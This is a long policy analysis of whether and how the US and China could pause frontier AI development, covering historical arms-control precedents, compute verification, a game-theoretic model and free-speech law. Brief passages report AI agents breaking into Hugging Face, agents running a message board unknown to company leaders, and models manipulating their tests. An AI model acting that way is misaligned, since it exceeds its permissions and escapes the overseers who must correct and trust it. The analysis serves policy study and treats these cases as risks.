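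The overhang also helps the leader regain its lead. In Gan's main case, a leader that paused for three years would fall behind, restart with far more chips and still finish first, after 39.6 months. This result again depends on a weak follower. If the follower's own research ran at 53% of the leader's speed, as Parrack's figures imply, it would finish in about 28 months even without copying anything, while the leader was still paused.

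These calculations assume that chip purchases continue as before. Companies forbidden to train better models would probably buy fewer chips, although they would still need some to serve customers. A government could also restrict hardware. The moratorium on new data centres that Sanders proposed in March would limit the American overhang, but China could keep building. The United States would then lose some of the compute advantage that lets it slow down without falling behind.

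## Whether other countries follow one that goes first

A leading country that halts alone probably has little more than a year before its rivals catch up, so a longer pause depends on whether they stop too. Supporters of going first hope that the example will persuade rivals to follow. There are three well-documented precedents: the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, and the United States banned ozone-destroying gases from most spray cans in 1978. A treaty followed each time, but only after two to nine years, and the example was never enough by itself.

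### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. Over the next three years the government destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign reporters and began converting its laboratories to civilian work. The United States gave up little, since it still had nuclear weapons and, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, ended the programme for its lack of "military usefulness".

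The diplomatic results came quickly. Britain, which had also abandoned such weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971, and countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. According to Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the American and Soviet negotiators dropped the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. A country could therefore join without letting anyone check its laboratories.

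At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a vast expansion of its own programme. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 facilities, some of which were meant to start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Western governments had no inside account of it until the director of one institute defected in 1989. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it as many as fifteen times, but he denied its existence. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

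American restraint probably did not cause this expansion. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, and Zilinskas traces its growth largely to domestic politics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, feared that his country was falling behind in genetics and saw that the armed forces could pay for it to catch up. He reportedly said that the Communist Party's Central Committee would not fund ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. The generals were used to copying Western technology, believed that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, and expected to keep the work secret. A secret arsenal was also attractive because no enemy would have prepared a defence against it.

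The American decision may even have helped the Soviet officers who thought biological weapons were useless. But General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, could reply that the Americans had just moved their work into companies and universities. In August 1972 four Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. Their leader complained that the visit was superficial, but even a thorough inspection of those buildings could not have ruled out secret work elsewhere.

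The United States had also encouraged the suspicion. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the Army continued a deception operation in which a double agent told Moscow that the American programme had secretly survived. Officials in the White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who co-wrote the main history of the Soviet programme, call the deception operation "a horrendous mistake". The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises their view that it may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their stronger conclusion that Soviet officials seem to have made more anthrax because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing so. But the known Soviet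 documents date from 1986 to 1992 and contain no mention of the deception, so nobody can say how much it influenced the Soviets.

### Nuclear tests

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the halt as unilateral, whereas CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) says it was conditional on the United States and Britain stopping as well. The Soviet Union gave up little at first, because it had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one.

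The announcement put Washington under pressure. People around the world feared radioactive fallout, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. President Eisenhower had complained that year that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

Before halting tests, Eisenhower agreed with the British and Soviet leaders to ask scientists whether anyone could detect violations. The scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished their report, Eisenhower offered to halt tests for a year if the other two countries did the same. The timing suggests that public pressure made him look for a way to stop, but that he first wanted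 some assurance that cheating could be detected. All three countries then rushed through more tests in September and October, so the Soviet Union had abandoned its own halt before the joint one began.

The joint moratorium on nuclear tests lasted nearly three years without a treaty or any inspections. Nobody could hide a large explosion in the air, but a small one underground looked much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so a country could cheat and keep improving its warheads. American negotiators therefore wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, originally up to 20 times a year. The Soviet government never offered more than about three visits a year.

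Both governments had other reasons for their positions. Eisenhower saw inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Moscow had greatly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver. The Soviet Union, as the weaker side, therefore had a reason to refuse inspection even if it did not intend to cheat.

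The moratorium also did not cover countries that were still developing nuclear weapons. France carried out its first test in February 1960, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* notes. Military leaders in Washington and Moscow wanted to resume testing, and Khrushchev did so on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. That delay did not persuade Khrushchev to stop, and the two countries held more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

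A second attempt went better. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy called for new talks and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, and the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. Of the three cases, this comes closest to a first move that worked, but the speech was not the only cause. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, their leaders had been writing to each other in secret, and Burr and Montford show that both governments hoped a treaty would isolate China.

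The treaty also required much less than either government had first sought. It banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests, which had caused the argument about inspectors. Underground testing became routine. France and China refused to sign and tested in the air for years afterwards.

### CFCs

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In March 1978 American regulators ordered an end to most uses of CFCs in spray cans. Much of the industry had already moved away from them. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) reports that emissions from spray cans had fallen from 511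 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

Historians disagree about how much the United States gave up because they are counting different costs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, say the ban cost American producers an estimated 20% of the world market. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, calls such bans "zero-cost unilateral moves" because pump sprays were a cheap replacement. People who bought deodorant lost almost nothing, but the chemical company DuPont, the largest producer, lost many sales.

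A few other countries acted in the late 1970s, but the main European governments refused to copy the American ban on CFCs in spray cans. In 1980 the European Community agreed only to cut this use by 30%. European companies could see what the Americans had done but had no reason to follow, since they could keep selling a profitable product while the whole world shared the damage. By the mid-1980s, growing sales of CFCs for refrigerators, car air conditioning and foam had more than cancelled out the reduction from the American ban.

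In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont backed international limits, and in September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. DuPont said publicly that it had followed the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. CFCs had become cheap and barely profitable, partly because the spray-can ban had left American factories with too much capacity. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. DuPont also expected strict American rules anyway and wanted its European competitors to face the same limits.

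This suggests that the American ban helped bring about the treaty by giving American companies a reason to want the same rules for everyone, not by inspiring other governments. The ban had made the old product less profitable for those companies.

The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later imports of products that contained them. They also threatened to ban goods made with CFCs, such as electronics. A country that refused to join would lose export markets, and would lose more of them with each new member. Dugoua cites economists who credit these measures with making the agreement enforceable and its membership almost universal. Financial aid also encouraged countries to join. Developing countries had used less than 20% of the world's CFCs and objected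 to paying for a problem they had hardly caused, so in 1990 the richer members agreed to create a fund for them.

Few patents or scientific articles mentioned substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, which counts against the common account that the treaty succeeded because good substitutes already existed. Dugoua counted the patents and articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes and compared them with those on similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Neither the spray-can bans nor consumer pressure had raised the number. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% by one method and 135% by another. The rise was gradual, whereas a burst of patents should have followed the signing if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

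The older account is partly right, because chemists had known of the molecules for decades. But companies lacked a reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars making them usable. DuPont had stopped funding that research in the early 1980s, while the American spray-can ban was in force. A modest but binding first treaty restarted the research, which made deeper cuts cheaper and let governments agree on a complete phase-out in 1990.

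### How AI compares

| | Biological weapons | Nuclear tests | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Almost none | None | About $1 billion a year | US investment could reach 2.5% of GDP in 2027 |
| What outsiders can see | Very little | Tests in the air, but not all those underground | Sales by a few large producers | Large data centres, but not what their chips are doing |
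| Who could do it | Two main powers, and others with modern laboratories | Three countries in 1958, five by 1964 | Fewer than six major producers | Two leading countries and a handful of companies, with others months behind |
| What could replace it | Nuclear weapons | Underground tests | Pump sprays, then new chemicals | Existing models and narrower tools |

The clearest difference between CFCs and AI is in the commercial stakes. CFCs were one of DuPont's many products, while frontier models are almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. DuPont also had something more profitable to sell after a ban, and AI companies have no equivalent. If Congress imposed a national pause, AI companies would probably lobby for the same limits on China, as DuPont did for limits on its European competitors, but they would have at least as much reason to lobby for repeal.

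DuPont's example weakens David Sacks's objection that the leading AI companies call for slower progress to get rules that favour them. DuPont wanted such rules too, and they still protected the ozone layer. A developer that was unusually good at showing its models were safe might support a demanding safety standard for similar reasons, but the fact that it would profit wouldn't determine whether the standard was any good.

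AI development is harder to detect than nuclear tests in the air but easier to detect than biological weapons work. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether it is training a new model or serving customers. American data centres would keep running during a pause, so Chinese officials might suspect that the dangerous work had only moved, as Smirnov claimed in the 1970s. China could also have Khrushchev's reason for refusing inspectors, who might discover how many smuggled chips it has or how far behind it is. According to research cited by Gan, arms control is rare because the openness that would prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses.

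The small number of leading countries is more encouraging. Gan points out that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, as would be the case in a pause between the United States and China. But France and China tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after the three original nuclear powers had agreed to stop, and more countries could build advanced AI as methods spread.

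Trade measures pushed countries to join the agreement on CFCs, and chip controls could have some of the same effect for AI. MIRI's draft treaty would deny chips to countries that stay out, and members could also close their markets to AI services from those countries, if trade law allows it. Such penalties would work best against a country that depends on imported chips and foreign customers. China would have less to lose than most, and less each year, because it has a huge domestic market and is building its own chip industry.

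Existing models and narrower tools can replace some of what a pause would forbid, but they can't provide the military and economic advantage that governments hope to gain from the most capable AI. The United States could give up biological weapons easily because it had a stronger deterrent, but no country has a comparable alternative to frontier AI.

Diplomacy was also slow in all three cases. The biological weapons treaty came more than two years after Nixon's decision, the test ban treaty more than five years after the first Soviet halt, and the Montreal Protocol more than nine years after the American ban. A leading AI country that stopped would probably lose its lead in the time any of these treaties took, but probably not in the less than five months Eisenhower took to respond to the Soviet test halt. A country that went first on AI would therefore be safer if it slowed down instead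 of stopping, or if it set a date to resume should no other country join.

### Since September 2026

The argument that companies imitate one another's restraint comes mainly from Anthropic. In his November essay, Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes one way it works. When someone turns down other companies to join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. After a few such conversations, he says, the companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's recollection about his own company, and interest in a practice doesn't show that a company adopted it. But DuPont provides an independent example of companies competing for credit. In 1988 one of its vice-presidents urged colleagues to announce an end to CFC production before a rival did, and the company announced it within days.

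Amodei's main example of reciprocity since September is outside evaluation, which Anthropic committed to unilaterally. The White House accord followed 17 days after his first essay, and he says it "advocated similar steps across the industry". The order of events fits his account, but the accord has other likely causes. The government organised it, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. The signatories also promised less than Anthropic, because they must hire an outside auditor but need not give it the daily access that Anthropic offered. The deadline for hiring an auditor has not yet passed, so it is too early to know how many signatories will do so.

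The exchange of perplexity figures between OpenAI and Anthropic is better evidence, because Anthropic responded to OpenAI's proposal for shared limits by publishing its own figures within days. Both companies disclosed some information they had kept secret, but neither slowed its AI development.

Anthropic's postponed training run and 14-day wait slow the company down a little. The White House accord does not commit any other company to a similar delay, and OpenAI's proposal does not require any developer to go first.

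The US government has not slowed its companies, so China has not yet had any American restraint to match. The main result between governments so far is the planned hotline for AI incidents. The United States and China negotiated it together, so it does not show that either would copy the other's restraint. The Chinese commerce ministry's hostile reply to Amodei's first essay does not show that China would refuse to follow American restraint, because he also wanted to keep chips from China.

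## What keeps a mutual pause in force

When two rival countries pause together, neither falls behind the other, so they can stop for longer than either safely could alone. But each would gain by secretly resuming work while the other waited. The pause will last only if each country can catch the other cheating early enough to respond, using monitoring whose burdens it is willing to accept.

### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

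The AI Futures Project's Plan A shows roughly what inspectors would have to check. As Gan summarises it, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, companies train models only in audited clusters, and research is open to view. Inspectors could do some of this today, but the methods for checking what chips are computing are mostly unproven.

| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | Does it work today? |
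|---|---|---|
| How many chips a country has | Sales records and counts at declared sites | Yes for declared chips, but not for hidden ones |
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, electricity records and visits | Yes for the largest sites |
| Whether chips are training a model or serving customers | Power and network measurements | Partly |
| What a declared training run did | Repeating parts of it from saved copies | Only in small experiments |
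| What software a chip is running | A report signed by the chip itself | Yes, but the chip's owner may be able to fake it |

Inspectors can easily count the chips in a declared building, but they also have to know whether a country has declared every building. CNAS's middle estimate was that smugglers brought 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. At the speed MIRI assumes for an H100, that many chips working together would take about a day to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold for the Sanders-Casar pause. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would take about four months.

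Data centres would still serve customers during a pause, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Pretraining is visible in power use and network traffic because thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange data. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because the model spends much of its time generating answers, just as it does for customers.

Inspectors could audit a permitted training run by having the developer save copies of the model at intervals. They would then pick two successive copies and repeat the training between them with the recorded data. If the result nearly matched the later copy, the record of that stretch would probably be accurate. This would not reveal a second run that the developer never recorded, so inspectors would also have to account for how every chip was used over time.

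Chips could do some of this accounting. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can sign a report of the software they are running, a feature meant to reassure customers who rent them. But in October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that can fake this kind of report using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a government that wanted to cheat would have for every server on its territory.

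An agreement signed soon would therefore depend mostly on chip counts, electricity meters, resident inspectors, informants and spies. These methods would probably expose a very large secret project but could easily miss a small one. Better algorithms make small projects more dangerous every year.

### Why inspection can itself be a threat

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because states fear what inspectors might learn. Inspections of AI development could expose China's smuggled chips and technical weaknesses. The United States could lose its lead if an inspector read an American company's training code and took its methods home. Both countries would also be showing a rival which sites to sabotage in a war.

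Inspectors could protect secrets by collecting less information. A power meter reveals almost nothing about how a model works, and a chip could in principle confirm that its use complied with the rules without disclosing anything else. But power readings cannot resolve every doubt about compliance, and nobody has shown that a chip's report can be trusted when a government has reason to fake it. Until somebody does, stronger proof of compliance will usually require disclosing more secrets.

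### Gan's agreement game

To find out when two self-interested governments would keep an agreement, Gan uses a game in which the leader proposes an amount of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring, and each then either pauses or secretly carries on. Before the cost of monitoring, the outcomes have these values for a country:

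| Outcome for the country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each calculation starts with the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which is 90% if neither country advances, 80% if one does and 60% if both do. Survival is worth 1, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one of them breaks out. The calculation then subtracts 0.8 if the country develops AI or 0.2 if it pauses. Gan assumed all these numbers and acknowledges that there is no evidence for the values of survival and control.

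Without monitoring, a country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a mutual pause. If governments feared AI enough to prefer a mutual pause to successfully breaking out of it, they would be in an assurance game, and an agreement would need much less policing.

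Monitoring can make cheating unattractive. Suppose monitors uncover a secret project at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the other country can restore an even race if it learns of the project within *w* months, its response window. The chance that the project stays secret for that long is e^(−mw). A cheat then gets 3.2, but one who is caught in time gets only 1.0. Pausing is at least as good as cheating if:

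e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2. The monitoring is therefore strong enough to deter a breakout if:

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w

It also has to be cheap enough. Each country pays 27m for monitoring and joins only if it still does at least as well as in a race:

2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, or m ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if 0.383/w is at most 0.0556, so the response window, w, must be at least 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the burden of enough monitoring to prevent cheating exceeds the benefit of the agreement.

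At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, so the leader has 12 months to respond to a breakout. Deterrence then requires only 0.0319 findings a month, which gives a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. That chance is enough because a country that is caught loses the benefits of the pause.

With only the monitoring that Gan's deterrence condition requires, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring with a 50% chance of catching it would cost each country about 1.56, slightly more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, and a 90% chance would cost about 5.2. Few governments would knowingly accept a 68% chance of missing a violation on a matter of national survival, so they might demand far more monitoring than the condition requires.

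Even when both conditions are met, countries may still race each other, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

### Why time runs out

Companies keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and needs less time to reach the leader's frozen capability level, even though the gap has not changed.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed a month | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs | Can the agreement hold? |
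|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for enough monitoring. Plan A's pause would last five years, more than three times as long as this 18.9-month limit. The next table shows how changing one assumption affects the limit.

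| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed, not 13% | 2.5 |
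| The follower's response window also shrinks as compute grows | 12.4 |

Shared safety research helps keep a mutual pause in force by making it safer. In Gan's simulation, a three-year mutual pause carries about a third less risk if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Applying the same cut to the game's assumed 10% risk raises the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The shortest workable window falls to 5.44 months. The agreement lasts longer than in the main example unless checking the safety research adds more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

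Limiting new chips would deal with the cause directly. If neither country's compute grew, the response window would not shrink. But chipmakers would lose sales, companies would have less capacity to serve customers, and inspectors would have to watch chip factories as well as data centres.

Any damage to security from letting inspectors in would make a pause harder to sustain, but Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If that damage came to another 0.5 for each country, the shortest workable window would rise to 10.3 months, and the agreement could hold for less than six months.

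The main example also assumes a weak follower. If Chinese companies do research at about 53% of American speed, as Parrack estimates, China would catch up in roughly seven months, and the agreement would barely be workable on its first day. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause and also reduce the shortest catch-up time at which an agreement is workable to 3.45 months, so even two countries with equal compute and a six-month gap in capability could start one.

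Gan may be too pessimistic about how long an agreement would hold, because the game treats a country as having lost once its rival overtakes it. In the simulation, a leader that waited out a full three-year pause would still finish first after it restarted, so an agreement could hold for longer if both governments cared only about who finished first.

### When the threat to restart is not believable

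Deterrence works in the game because a country that catches its rival cheating prefers restarting (a payoff of 1.0) to waiting (0.6). That would change if racing carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, as it does in Gan's main simulation. The leader would then rather fall behind than race, the follower would know it, and no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

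If an AI race carried a milder risk of 28%, a country would be willing from the first day to restart development, but avoiding the race would be worth less to it. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement would fail almost immediately, and at half that cost it would last about five months.

People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone cannot rely on a threat to resume building it. MIRI's draft treaty relies instead on threats of sanctions, sabotage and military strikes, which a government might carry out even if it was too frightened to resume development.

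### How much safer a mutual pause would be

Gan also simulates what happens if both countries keep to the agreement. If all danger ends when the first country finishes development, a 12-month mutual pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause reduces it to 7%. The leader pausing alone for a year would reduce the risk to 29%, so most of the extra benefit of a mutual pause comes from the second year, when a leader that had paused alone would have fallen behind. In the main example, however, the agreement breaks down about five months before the second year ends.

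If the follower's development remains dangerous after the leader finishes, however, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% risk. Both countries resume when the pause ends, and the follower, which learns about safety half as fast in these simulations, still has to go through the most dangerous stage. Such a pause would need rules for what happens afterwards, especially about sharing safety methods. The 7% risk also depends on how quickly AI improves after the restart. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the same pause would leave a 26% risk.

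### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has offered to slow its development. Trump and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Those talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

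At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

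By mid-November, neither government had explained publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a well-run hotline would do little to enforce a pause, because each government would report on its own country's models and would have no reason to report a secret project. A government might also learn of an accident late. An OpenAI team noticed its agents' message board in May, but the company's leaders still did not know in July.

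Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said competition would not affect this agreement, but added that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

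Three days before the meeting, Washington also tightened its chip controls, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own chip industry. If he is right, an offer to relax export controls in return for a verified slowdown may be worth less to Beijing than American supporters of such a deal assume.

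### China's position on limits

Chinese officials support controls against accidents and misuse, but they have not endorsed a slowdown. Two days after Amodei's September essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A pause could serve these aims, but so could better monitoring while models keep improving.

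Some of the government's advisers are more openly opposed. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted rules to make AI trustworthy rather than hold it back. He was rejecting calls from American companies, one of which also wants to keep chips from China, so his remark does not show how Beijing would respond to an offer of equal restraint from Washington.

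On 8 December, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether it agreed with Amodei's latest view. The reporter said Amodei opposed a pause by the American industry alone but supported one that was truly global and verifiable and included China. According to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026), the spokesperson Mao Ning neither accepted nor rejected the idea. She said that governments should judge carefully how far to regulate and improve their measures against loss of control, and that China supported work towards a global framework at the United Nations.

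The UN is a slow place to arrange a pause that depends mainly on two countries, and Trump has rejected international supervision there. But China has reasons to prefer the UN. Chen reports that at its first global dialogue on AI governance in July, China's ambassador in Geneva talked about helping other countries share the benefits of AI. Many of those countries would probably resist an agreement that froze the current ranking of countries in AI.

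### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two governments can reach an agreement without trusting each other. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. Wagman says the governments need to agree only on a few outcomes that would hurt both, such as losing control of AI that can copy itself or enabling a biological attack, and not on privacy, censorship or military use.

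She would not negotiate a general speed limit. The two governments would instead choose warning signs in advance, and when these showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. Her suggested signs include:

- AI doing much more AI research without human help;
- models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests;
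- rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual increases in the use of compute;
- development practices that make it harder for people to see what AI is doing.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but argues that cheating only has to be detectable and have serious enough consequences that each country prefers to comply. Gan's game-theoretic model supports this argument. In its main example, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough for both countries to prefer compliance, even if neither believes the other's promises.

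But her warning signs could be harder to check than a halt in training. Outsiders can see some increases in compute, but only people with access to a company's models and records can tell how much research AI is doing or whether a model is trying to deceive its testers. Independent evaluators inside the companies could check these signs, but Beijing would have no more reason to trust an American evaluator than an American company. Wagman concedes that such evaluators would not solve the problem between rival governments.

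The timing would also be unequal. Chen reports that on 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability in its own safety framework. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are six to seven months behind in hacking skills. If each country had to stop only when its own models reached a threshold, American companies would stop first and Chinese companies could continue until they caught up. To prevent this, both countries would have to stop when either one's models reached the threshold, but China would then have to halt while it was still behind.

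In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher at Deakin University, expects a mutual pause to fail even in its most reasonable form, a conditional slowdown among the few countries and companies able to build frontier AI. He reasons that each country would have to give up an advantage today without being able to confirm that its rival had done the same. Inspectors can examine uranium centrifuges, he argues, but "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor", because data, algorithms, chips and talent are spread across the world economy.

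Amir prefers limits that benefit a country whether or not its rivals observe them. One is a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force, since letting machines escalate a conflict endangers a military's own country first. Another is a direct line between governments for when an automated system raises an alarm. These closely resemble what Trump and Xi have agreed on so far, which suggests that Amir is right about what the two governments will accept for now. But neither measure slows AI development, and even the rule on lethal force may need some policing if an army without human checks can react faster than one with them.

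His case against a pause is weaker where it relies on violations being hard to detect. Inspectors can notice a very large undeclared data centre without examining a model, and the supply of advanced chips is much more concentrated than the supply of data or talent. His case is stronger on small secret projects and the speed of a breakout. If China could catch up in seven months, an inspector who found a secret project in the eighth month would be too late.

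## Free-speech objections to each option

An American court could strike down a restraint on AI development even if other countries were ready to match it. The First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech", and some courts have treated computer code as speech. A developer could therefore argue that a ban on building or publishing an AI model is censorship, which the government must justify far more fully than an ordinary safety rule. No court appears to have decided whether training a model or publishing its weights counts as speech. Existing cases suggest that a limit on compute would be the easiest restraint to defend and a ban on publishing research the hardest.

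### How courts judge a restriction

A court first asks whether a law affects speech. If it does, the court looks at the government's reason for the restriction and at whether the law punishes speech afterwards or blocks it in advance.

| What the law restricts | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct that expresses nothing | A rational reason | The law stands |
| Conduct that partly expresses something, or speech for reasons unrelated to its message | An important aim, and no more burden on speech than the aim requires ("intermediate scrutiny") | The law often stands |
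| Speech, because of its message | A compelling aim that the law is narrowly designed to serve ("strict scrutiny") | The law usually falls |
| Publication, by an order in advance ("prior restraint") | In national security cases, direct, immediate and irreparable harm | The order nearly always falls |

The usual test for conduct that is partly expressive comes from *United States v. O'Brien*. David O'Brien burned his draft card in 1966 to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1968 because the government needed people to keep their cards to run the draft, regardless of what burning one was meant to express.

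### When code counts as speech

The early cases concerned encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and a paper about it, and the State Department required an export licence for both. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the case ended before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

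In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score. But it held that the government could regulate what the code did, subject to intermediate scrutiny, and it left open whether the encryption rules met that standard. A third court applied the same standard in 2001 and upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

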